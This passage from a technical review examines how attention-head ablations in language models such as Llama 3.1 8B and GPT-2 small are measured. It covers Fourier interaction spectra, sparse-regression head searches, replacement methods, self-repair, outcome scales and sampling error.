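The fitted spectra differ between the three groups of layers. The table gives the share of spectral energy, leaving out the constant term.

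| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Interactions account for 20% of the energy in the first three layers and 49% in the last three, and the whole increase comes from pairs of heads in the same layer. Each three-layer group has 4,560 pairs of heads, of which 1,488 are in the same layer, so these pairs would hold about a third of the interaction energy if it were spread evenly. They hold 40% in the first group, 70% in the second and 80% in the third.

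One possible reason is that heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output, so they are more likely to do the same job in parallel than to depend on each other. Another is that Llama models divide the heads of each layer into small groups, and heads in a group use different queries but the same keys and values. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several important heads for one task in the same group, as would happen if those heads used the same information. Neither explanation accounts for the increase in later layers, and Butler and colleagues did not test an explanation.

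The shares describe the fitted proxy, and Butler and colleagues do not report its R² for heads. Because the shares are proportions, the interaction share can rise when single-head effects shrink, even if the interactions do not grow.

Scaling up the remaining heads also creates interactions within a layer, because each head's contribution then depends on how many other heads in the layer are kept. These interactions are probably small. If the outcome depended linearly on the layer's output, they would have only about 3% as much energy as the single-head effects. But the scaling would change what a single-head effect means. Removing a head whose contribution equals the average of the heads kept in its layer would change nothing, because scaling up the others would exactly replace its contribution.

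### How coarse is accuracy on 120 questions?

Accuracy on 120 questions changes in steps of 0.8 percentage points, but this has little effect on the coefficients because each one averages over thousands of patterns. The choice of questions has a larger effect. At 75% accuracy, a different sample of 120 questions would typically change the result by about 4 points. An interaction that affects only a few questions may be a real feature of the spectrum for one set of 120 and disappear for another. Recording which questions the model got right under each pattern would show how much each coefficient varies between questions.

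Counting correct answers can also create interactions that are absent from the logits. Suppose three heads each add one unit to a logit difference, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least two. The logit difference is additive, but the score is the majority function described earlier, whose three-way coefficient accounts for 25% of the variance. Some of the interaction energy in the table could therefore come from the scoring. Repeating the analysis with the logit difference as the outcome would help separate interactions created by the scoring from those already in the logits.

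### Finding heads with an additive fit

Bair and colleagues wanted to find the few heads whose removal most hurts performance on a task. The obvious method is to ablate each head alone and choose the five with the largest losses. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, this one-shot method takes 1,024 evaluations. A greedy version removes the most damaging head, retests the rest, and repeats until it has removed five, which takes about 5,120 evaluations.

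Their alternative ablates many heads at once and makes two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. Additivity means that the loss from ablating several heads is roughly the sum of their separate losses. Let a′_j be 1 if head j is ablated and 0 if it is on. The model for the accuracy y is

y = β₀ + Σ_j x_j a′_j + ε

where β₀ is the accuracy of the intact network, x_j is the change from ablating head j, and ε includes all the interactions. This is the expansion anchored at the intact network, cut off after the single-head terms. A LASSO estimates the x_j, and the five most negative ones identify the heads.

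Bair and colleagues assume additivity only near the intact network and only for the few heads that matter, so they ablate just 1% to 5% of the heads in each pattern. Ablating many more would damage the whole model and hide the effects of individual heads.

In compressed sensing, the number of patterns needed to find k important heads among N grows in proportion to k log(N/k). With five important heads among 1,024, this expression is about 27 using natural logarithms. Doubling the number of heads adds only 3.5 to it, but doubles the evaluations needed to test heads one at a time. The formula gives only the growth rate, not the actual number of patterns needed, and Bair and colleagues use it as an informal motivation. They used 100 to 400 patterns.

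They compared two ways of drawing the patterns, Bernoulli sampling and stratified sampling. Bernoulli sampling ablates each head independently with a fixed probability. With 100 patterns and a probability of 2%, it ablates each head twice on average. But it has a 0.98^100, or 13%, chance of never ablating a given head, so about 136 of the 1,024 heads would go untested. Stratified sampling avoids this by ablating every head about the same number of times.

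The table gives the damage, in percentage points, to Llama 3.1 8B from ablating the five heads that each method selected. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems and MBPP of short programming tasks. For swearing, the outcome is the number of swear words the model writes, relative to the intact model. The number of evaluations is in brackets.

| Task | Greedy (5,120) | One-shot (1,024) | LASSO, Bernoulli | LASSO, stratified |
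|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Code (MBPP) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

On maths, stratified sampling did about as much damage as the one-shot method with a tenth of the evaluations, and it used about 50 times fewer evaluations than the greedy method. These comparisons exclude the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 patterns, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads ablated, and keeping the combination whose selected heads do the most damage. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 evaluations, which is more than the one-shot method needs but only about a third of what the greedy method needs.

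The effects are nevertheless large and fairly specific. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ablating five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 23 to 60 points. The largest drop was in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 82.6% to 22.1%. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.3 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6 points. Ablating the heads that the method found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points.

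The selected heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept these heads and ablated most of the others, performance was poor.

### Unstable lists and universal heads

The damage was more consistent than the lists of heads. On GSM8K, Bair and colleagues compared the heads the method found using 100 patterns to those found by testing every head alone. Averaged over three runs, the method found only half of the top two, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 patterns, it found two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. They explain that only two heads matter much for this task, head 21 of layer 16 (L16H21) and head 13 of layer 15 (L15H13), so the order of the rest is largely noise.

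The design makes such errors likely. With 100 patterns and 2% of heads ablated, each head is ablated in only two patterns, along with about 20 others each time. Bair and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 maths problems during the search, so a single outcome has a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a head whose ablation lowers accuracy by 30 points, but not one whose ablation lowers it by 3.

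Ablating some heads impairs a model on almost every task. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating L1H29 alone reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to about 1%, and the model often repeated a single sentence from its reasoning. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and exclude them from the lists of task-specific heads.

The effects of ablating universal heads are far from additive. With L1H29 off, the model fails nearly every maths problem, so ablating another head cannot reduce accuracy much further. A head that is harmless to ablate can also look important if the few patterns that ablate it happen to ablate L1H29 too.

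L1H29 is also in the first three layers of the model that Butler and colleagues studied, where layer numbers start from 1 instead of 0. Ablating it alone lowered MMLU accuracy by 45 points in Bair and colleagues' experiments. Half of the patterns for the first three layers ablate this head, so a large part of the 80% single-head share could come from L1H29. The rescaling and the restriction to history questions make it hard to tell how large.

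### Are the effects additive?

Bair and colleagues justify additivity by the success of the method and did not test it directly. Their comparison of greedy and one-shot selection offers a better test. If losses were exactly additive, ablating one head would not affect how much ablating another changes the loss, so both methods would select the same five heads.

The two lists differ on all four tasks, sharing three heads for maths, two for rhyming and only one each for code and swearing. Ablating the greedy set also did more damage on every task, by 3 to 28 points. Tied scores and randomness in the generated text could explain some of the differences, particularly for swearing, where the search used only six prompts. But the consistent advantage of greedy selection suggests that some heads become important only after others are ablated, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small.

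The swearing results contain another departure from additivity. Ablating L11H2 alone removed 82% of the swear words, but ablating the one-shot set, which includes L11H2, removed only 60%. The other four heads were in the set because ablating each one alone had seemed to reduce swearing, so if the effects were additive, ablating the whole set should have removed at least 82%.

The two main maths heads also interact. Ablating the first head on the sparse-regression list, apparently L15H13, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 28 points. L16H21 ranked above L15H13 when every head was tested alone, so ablating it alone should lower accuracy by at least a similar amount. Two such losses add up to about 56 points, but ablating both heads lowered accuracy by only 35. The intact model scored 78.5%, so accuracy could have fallen further.

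A joint loss below the sum means that the heads are synergistic. Earlier research on the same model found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. A calculation needs both numbers, so a plausible explanation is that removing either head causes much of the loss that removing both would.

This interaction makes the search easier. Ablating either head alone does most of the damage, so a method that finds only one of them still appears to succeed. That may be why using 100 patterns produced a large average drop in accuracy even though it identified only half of the top two heads. Redundant heads make the search harder, because a method has to find all of them before the damage appears.

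### Every combination of five heads

Measuring every combination of a few heads can isolate these interactions, which random patterns over a thousand heads cannot do. *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* (Quirke, 2026), another version of the study of five-head subsets described earlier, used both approaches. Its outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over 25 prompts for each kind of task.

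Quirke first selected heads by ablating each one alone, then checked whether ablating random patterns of heads would identify the same ones. One run used 256 patterns with 32 heads ablated in each. A second used 1,024 patterns with eight heads ablated in each, to reduce the general damage from ablating many at once. For a model with 1,024 heads, both runs ablate each head eight times on average, but alongside 31 other heads in the first run and only seven in the second.

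Quirke estimated the effects with orthogonal matching pursuit, which starts with no heads and adds the one that best matches the remaining error. After each addition, the algorithm refits the coefficients of all the heads chosen so far and recalculates the error. Quirke stopped at 20 heads per task. Unlike a LASSO, the method does not shrink the chosen coefficients towards zero, but it never removes a head it added by mistake.

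Ablating heads in random patterns recovered L23H12, the dominant head for arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, and the top-ranked head for questions about digits in Llama-3-8B, but not all the other selected heads in the five-head sets. Ablating L23H12 alone lowered the log-probability by 0.258, while ablating any of the other four heads in its set lowered it by less than 0.05. The reductions for the five Llama heads were much closer together, ranging from 0.095 to 0.177.

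A missing head is not necessarily an error, because Quirke selected heads whose ablation damaged one task more than others, while the regression looked for any head whose ablation damaged the task. This difference may also explain why the two maths heads from Llama 3.1 8B are missing from Quirke's arithmetic list for the closely related Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, L16H21 ranks first for time calculations, and L15H13 is among the top five for dates. If these heads serve several kinds of calculation, they would not count as specific to arithmetic.

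Quirke also found that sparsity holds better for some tasks than others. In Qwen, the damage on arithmetic, digits and times was concentrated in a few heads, but for several tasks in Llama and Mistral, many heads had small effects. Twenty coefficients could miss much of the total effect on those tasks.

The full factorial on each five-head set would give every interaction exactly, but Quirke says only that the effects are mostly additive and does not report the interaction values. The published losses still allow a partial check.

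| Model and task | Sum of the five separate losses | Joint loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 | −5% |
| Qwen, digits | 0.286 | 0.242 | −15% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 | −10% |
| Llama, digits | 0.631 | 0.545 | −14% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 | −10% |
| Mistral, digits | 0.718 | 0.543 | −24% |

The joint loss is always smaller than the sum, which suggests mild synergy near the intact network. This synergy could explain very little of the variance. In the Llama digits set, the joint loss is 0.086 below the sum. If the ten pairs of heads contributed equally to this gap, all the pair coefficients together would account for about 0.3% of the variance over the 32 patterns.

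The interactions could also be larger than the gap suggests. The gap is the sum of 26 interaction coefficients anchored at the intact network, one for each set of two or more heads, so positive and negative interactions could cancel. The full spectrum would distinguish small interactions from large ones that cancel in this sum, because its squared coefficients are never negative.

Quirke selected heads by ablating them one at a time, which also tends to leave out redundant heads like A and B. Near-additivity among the selected heads is therefore weak evidence of additivity in the rest of the model.

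### When does a search need interactions?

Bair and colleagues compared their method directly with ProxySPEX on maths in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the five heads that each method selected.

| Method | Heads searched | Patterns | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Additive LASSO | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Additive LASSO | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

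The additive method matched ProxySPEX with fewer patterns while searching more than ten times as many heads. Bair and colleagues conclude that estimating interactions is unnecessary for this purpose. The comparison supports their conclusion for a task dominated by two heads, where ablating either one alone does great damage.

The comparison is not a strong test of ProxySPEX. The 96 heads came from layers 14 to 16, which contain both of the main maths heads, so ProxySPEX had the advantage of searching the right layers. But it used only 500 patterns, a tenth of the number that Butler and colleagues used for the same number of heads. Bair and colleagues attribute the reduction to limited computing resources. The comparison also measures only the damage from ablating the chosen heads, not whether either method predicts the outcomes of other patterns or whether ProxySPEX found real interactions.

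The two methods also have different goals. Bair and colleagues look for a few heads whose removal harms a nearly intact model. Single-head effects are often enough for this because they describe what happens when most of the network is still running. Butler and colleagues look for the best heads to keep when up to half of a group is removed, and whether a head is worth keeping then depends on which others remain.

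In the three-head example, an additive fit would keep heads A and B, which give an outcome of 4, even though A and C give 5. ProxySPEX's lead in the pruning tests is consistent with this explanation, but the test set is small, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

Redundancy is the main risk for the additive method. The importance of two heads like A and B shows up only in patterns that ablate both. With 2% of heads ablated, a random pattern ablates both heads in a given pair with probability 0.0004, so the chance that at least one of 100 patterns does is about 4%. In Butler and colleagues' design, about 1,250 of the 5,000 patterns ablate both heads. Greedy selection does not reliably solve this problem, because ablating either A or B alone at the first step causes no damage.

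Groups of redundant heads could explain one of Bair and colleagues' failures. They looked for heads responsible for hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None of their methods produced a large drop in accuracy. Ablating five selected heads lowered it by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. The knowledge might instead be spread over many heads with small effects, or stored mostly outside the attention heads.

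## How much does the spectrum depend on how the ablation is done?

Butler and colleagues switched off about half of the 96 heads under study in each pattern, while Bair and colleagues switched off 1% to 5% of the heads in the whole model. Two such experiments can give different spectra for the same network, because a Fourier coefficient is an average over the patterns in the experiment. The spectrum also depends on what replaces a head's output, on the scale of the outcome and on sampling error.

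### How many heads should a pattern ablate?

A uniform spectrum over 96 heads describes a model with about 48 of them ablated, which can severely damage its performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found that ablating L1H31 alone damaged maths performance as badly as ablating the universal head L1H29. Three quarters of uniform patterns over the first three layers ablate at least one of these two heads, and the model would then fail most maths problems regardless of which other heads were ablated.

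Suppose instead that each head stays on with probability q, independently of the others. The ordinary parity functions are orthogonal only at q = 1/2, so we need a different function for each part i:

φ_i(S) = √(q/(1−q)) if part i is off, and −√((1−q)/q) if it is on

At q = 0.9 the two values are 3 and −1/3. The function averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, and its square averages 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. At q = 1/2 the values are +1 and −1, as before. For a larger set T, φ_T is the product of the functions of its parts. These products form the biased Fourier basis, and the coefficient F_q(T) is the average of f(S)φ_T(S) over patterns drawn with keep probability q. The squared coefficients of the non-empty sets again add up to the variance. Each coefficient is a rescaled average interaction:

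F_q(T) = (−√(q(1−q)))^|T| × (average interaction of T over patterns drawn with q)

In the three-head example, switching A on adds 4 if B is off, which happens with probability 1 − q, and otherwise adds nothing. A's average effect is therefore 4(1 − q), which is 2 at q = 0.5, 0.4 at q = 0.9, and 0 in the intact network, where q = 1. Switching C on always adds 1.

| Keep probability q | Average effect of A | Variance share of A and B alone | C | AB interaction |
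|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 8% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.3% | 86% | 14% |

The interaction's share rises from 31% to 52% between q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, then falls, because when the network is almost intact, patterns that ablate both A and B are so rare that C accounts for most of the variance. So the same network can look mostly additive or mostly interactive, depending on q.

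If we know the whole uniform spectrum, we can calculate the average interaction at any other density:

Average interaction of T at q = (−2)^|T| Σ_{R⊇T} (1 − 2q)^(|R|−|T|) F(R)

The factor 1 − 2q is the average parity of each extra part in R. For A, the formula gives −2 × (−1 − (1 − 2q)) = 4(1 − q). As the keep probability q rises from 0 to 1, the result changes smoothly from the Möbius coefficient anchored at the fully ablated network to the interaction at the intact network. At q = 1/2, only the term for T remains.

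This conversion is unreliable for an estimated spectrum because it adds up many higher-order coefficients that the experiment measured poorly or missed. Reweighting the outcomes does not help, because a typical pattern at q = 0.9 keeps 86 of the 96 heads and 5,000 uniform patterns include none like it. An experimenter interested in that density has to run ablations at that density.

Uniform patterns still have advantages. They are the only independent patterns for which the basis functions are simple signs, and they weight every background equally, so they reveal redundant heads that look useless near the intact network. They also give the lowest error for a given outcome variance. With N patterns and outcome variance σ², the estimated average effect of a single head has a variance of about σ²/(Nq(1−q)), and that of a pair's average interaction is about σ²/(Nq²(1−q)²). For the same precision,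 a single head would need 13 times as many patterns at q = 0.98 as at q = 0.5, and a pair would need 163 times as many. Outcomes usually vary less near the intact network, which offsets part of this loss.

The right density depends on whether the aim is to prune the model or to find the heads that matter in normal use. Bair and colleagues chose the density for each task by the damage it helped them find. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used 1% for code and 5% for rhyming, and this difference makes coefficients from different tasks hard to compare. Repeating the experiment at a second density would show which effects persist.

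*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* also treats the density as an adjustable setting, but ablates a fixed fraction of the components in every pattern, which makes the switches slightly dependent. With 96 heads, the correlation between any two switches is −1/95, so the biased basis is still very nearly orthogonal.

### What should replace a head's output?

Besides zeros (zero ablation) or an average (mean ablation), a head's output can also be replaced with its output on another text. Resample ablation chooses that text at random. Counterfactual ablation uses a matched text that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.

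*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a head's output can harm the model. Deletion removes information about the current text, and only this harm reflects what the head contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which either makes the model treat the text as a different text or conflicts with the output of the remaining components. Later layers may then receive combinations of outputs that never occurred in training.

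To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model. They find this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the text can do less damage on average. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best one.

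They compared the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the Mary-and-John task.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation caused about nine times as much loss as optimal ablation, so most of that loss came from the choice of replacement. The two methods also ranked the components quite differently. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found zero ablation too aggressive, because models pruned with it had to keep more components to perform well.

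The choice of ablation method matters less for heads with very large effects. When Bair and colleagues ablated their five main maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 points with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs. This comparison covers only one kind of ablation pattern near the intact network, so it does not show that the two methods would also agree on interactions.

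Interactions are more sensitive to the replacement than single effects are. Anchored at the intact network, the three-head example is f = 5 − c′ − 4a′b′, where each variable is 1 if the head is off. Suppose a milder replacement moves each head only half as far from its normal output, and the outcome follows the same formula in between. Each "off" head then has the value 1/2, so ablating C lowers the outcome by 0.5 instead of 1, while ablating A and B together lowers it by 1 instead of 4. The Fourier coefficients of A, B, C and AB all become −0.25, and each accounts for 25% of the variance, which triples C's share.

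*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for the interaction between one component and the rest of the network. The size of the interaction is at most the distance the change of text moves the component, times the distance it moves the rest, times the maximum curvature of the outcome between these states. If the outcome responds linearly, there is no interaction, however far the change moves the two.

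They also measured each head's effect in two ways: by inserting its output from an altered text into a normal run, and by inserting its normal output into a run on the altered text. Without interactions, the two results would be equal. The two measures' rankings of the heads correlated at 0.996 when the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and at 0.919 when two names in the Mary-and-John sentences were swapped. The correlation fell to 0.509 for sentences with more substantial changes, and to 0.15 for the same comparison in GPT-2 medium. A network may therefore look additive only because the replacement was mild.

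Their replacements also show that the number of ablated heads can be a misleading guide to the damage. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. The other 118 heads must have contributed to the damage when their outputs were not replaced.

Li and Janson note that the best constant for a head under optimal ablation depends on which other parts are ablated, and optimising the constants separately for every pattern needed to compute a spectrum is impractical. One possible compromise is to train a single constant for each head over random patterns, then freeze it so that "off" means the same thing in every pattern. Resample ablation raises a similar problem, because replacements taken from different texts can conflict and so create extra interactions. Taking all the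 replacements in a pattern from one text keeps them consistent with each other.

### Can unnatural activations give misleading results?

According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common interventions often push a network's internal states outside the range that natural inputs produce. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* accepts this and defines its goal as predicting how the output responds to the shift. That is reasonable for predicting ablation outcomes, but it isn't enough to explain normal behaviour, because the intervention could activate a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs.

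Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when an intervention produced an unusual internal state. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had changed the answer through them.

On a task with gendered pronouns, two common measures of the distance between altered and natural activations did worse than chance at detecting interventions that worked through a hidden pathway. In every model, these interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked normally. A better check was to restrict later neurons to their ranges in natural runs and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but much less reliably when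 only their combination was unusual.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of optimised intervention on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen altered activations at one point in the network, so the low figures are weak evidence about patterns that zero half of the heads, but their neuron check could be run on a sample of ablation patterns.

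### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for part of the loss from ablating an earlier one. It does not require dropout, the suspected cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many late-layer heads of several models, though it was usually incomplete.

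Self-repair appears in a spectrum as an interaction like the one between A and B. To find backup heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much their effect grows once other heads are ablated. It applies this method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a network could produce this interaction without any head switching on in response to damage. They studied pairs of true and false statements in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separated the model's answers. They varied the strength, or dose, of this signal instead of only removing it. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Zero and mean ablation also correspond to doses on this scale, but the dose differs from prompt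 to prompt.

Between −1 and +1, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which means they worked against the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablating the signal's source only ends this opposition.

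The evidence covers only components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the straight lines did not extend to doses far below −1. Still, their argument exposes a limit of on/off experiments. Two measurements of a head always fit a straight line, so they cannot distinguish a backup that switches on below some threshold from a component that responds steadily. A third setting, such as half strength, could help distinguish them, but one coefficient per set would no longer be enough.

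### Does the interaction depend on the scale?

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 when heads D and E are both off, 0.2 when only one is on, and 0.4 when both are on. Turning on either head doubles the probability, whether or not the other is on. The heads therefore interact if the outcome is measured as a probability, but not if it is measured as a log-probability.

| Scale | Both off | Only D on | Only E on | Both on | Interaction |
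|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability | −2.30 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.41 | 0.17 |

The heads are synergistic on the probability and log-odds scales but additive on the log-probability scale. The interaction can also change sign. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, it is +0.1 (synergistic) on the probability scale and −0.22 (redundant) on the log-probability scale.

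Some interactions remain under any strictly increasing transformation of the outcome. In the three-head example, switching A on raises the outcome from 0 to 4 when B and C are off but leaves it at 4 when B is on and C is off. A strictly increasing transformation keeps the first gain positive and the second at zero, so it cannot make them equal. An interaction also remains if a head raises the outcome under some settings of the other heads and lowers it under others. Statisticians call these interactions non-removable. They are stronger evidence about the network than interactions that disappear on another scale.

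The logit difference is often a sensible default outcome to measure. As Ahmad and colleagues explain, each component's direct effect on a logit is its output multiplied by fixed weights, before a final normalisation step. These effects are additive, so interactions in the logit difference come from later components or the normalisation. If the outcome is accuracy, counting correct answers is another source of interactions.

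A researcher who saves the logits from every run can calculate several outcomes without running the model again and check whether an interaction keeps its sign across them. The average log-probability over many texts is not the logarithm of the average probability, so researchers should also report whether they transformed the outcomes before or after averaging.

### How large is the sampling error?

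With N uniformly random patterns, we can estimate F(T) by subtracting the mean outcome, multiplying by the parity function of T and averaging. The standard error is about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. For example, if σ is 0.1 and N is 5,000, the standard error is 0.0014. This error remains even if every measurement is exact, because all the other effects in the spectrum act as noise. If the average accuracy is 0.6 and we don't subtract it, the standard error rises to 0.0086.

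An error of 0.0014 can be larger than most interactions. If pairs account for 20% of the variance, spread evenly over the 4,560 pairs among 96 heads, each coefficient has a size of 0.00066, about half a standard error. The experiment could then show that pairs matter as a group without showing which ones matter.

Testing so many pairs also produces many false positives. Even if none of the interactions is real, about 4.6% of the 4,560 estimates, or about 200, will be more than two standard errors from zero. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 4.4 standard errors, or 0.0062, and keeps the chance of any false positive below about 5%.

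A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the m p-values in ascending order, finds the last one that is at most 0.05k/m, where k is its position in the list, and reports all effects up to and including that one. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the reported effects are false. Ahmad and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate at 5% when they counted their 68 components. Their tests included control components upstream of the signal, which the signal could not affect. Quirke used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in later experiments but acknowledges that it does not fully cover the earlier tests on attention heads.

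An ablation experiment can include a similar control by adding to the patterns a few dummy switches that are not connected to anything. Any interaction found to involve a dummy switch is false, so the number of these gives a rough estimate of how many of the other discoveries are false.

Ordinary p-values are also misleading after a LASSO or a tree has selected the largest effects, because noise makes some effects look large enough to be selected when they otherwise would not be. A simple remedy is to select the sets using one half of the patterns and estimate their coefficients using the other half.

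The usual check on a whole fit is held-out R², which compares its predictions f̂(S) with outcomes that played no part in fitting it:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(S) − f̂(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the mean of the held-out outcomes. R² can be meaningless when it is computed on the same patterns used for fitting. If the outcomes of 5,000 patterns were pure noise, an ordinary regression on all 96 single heads and 4,560 pairs would still give an R² of about 0.93 on those patterns, but it would not predict new ones. Comparing the held-out R² of fits with and without interactions shows whether the interactions improve the predictions. This comparison does not confirm each coefficient, because different sets of small interactions can predict almost equally well.

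Testing with new ablation patterns does not show whether the results hold for new texts, so a replication should change both. Bair and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds. The 60-point drop in Qwen 2.5 7B's maths accuracy had a standard deviation of only 4.4 points. Swearing in Qwen 2.5 14B fell by an average of 32.6%, with a standard deviation of 30.2, so a single run could have produced almost any result from no effect to a large one.

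### What can a coefficient show about mechanism?

Because the experimenter sets the switches at random, a reliably nonzero F(AB) shows that heads A and B have a joint causal effect on this outcome, with these texts, this replacement and this density. It does not show whether or how the heads communicate.

At least two mechanisms would produce the outcomes in the three-head example. Heads A and B might both write the same name into the residual stream, with later layers needing only one copy. Or B might be in a later layer than A and write the name only when A has not. The coefficient is the same in both cases. It is also symmetric between A and B, although information flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

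A researcher could tell these mechanisms apart by ablating A while holding B's output at its value in the intact network. If both heads always write the name, the outcome stays at 5. If B writes it only when A is missing, B's held output does not contain the name, and the outcome falls to 1. Ordinary on/off patterns do not include this test, because a head that is on always recomputes its output from the altered stream.

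Even a test of this kind would not reveal what information a head carries. Quirke studied L0H0, a head in Qwen2.5-7B whose ablation damaged calculations with clock times. Restoring the head's normal output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage, which might suggest that the head passes later layers information about whether to add or subtract. Quirke tested this by copying the head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209. But in a control where both questions used the same operation, copying the output raised the log-probability of the source question's answer by 1.338. The head was evidently carrying general information about the source question, and a large coefficient for L0H0 would not have distinguished this from information about the operation alone.
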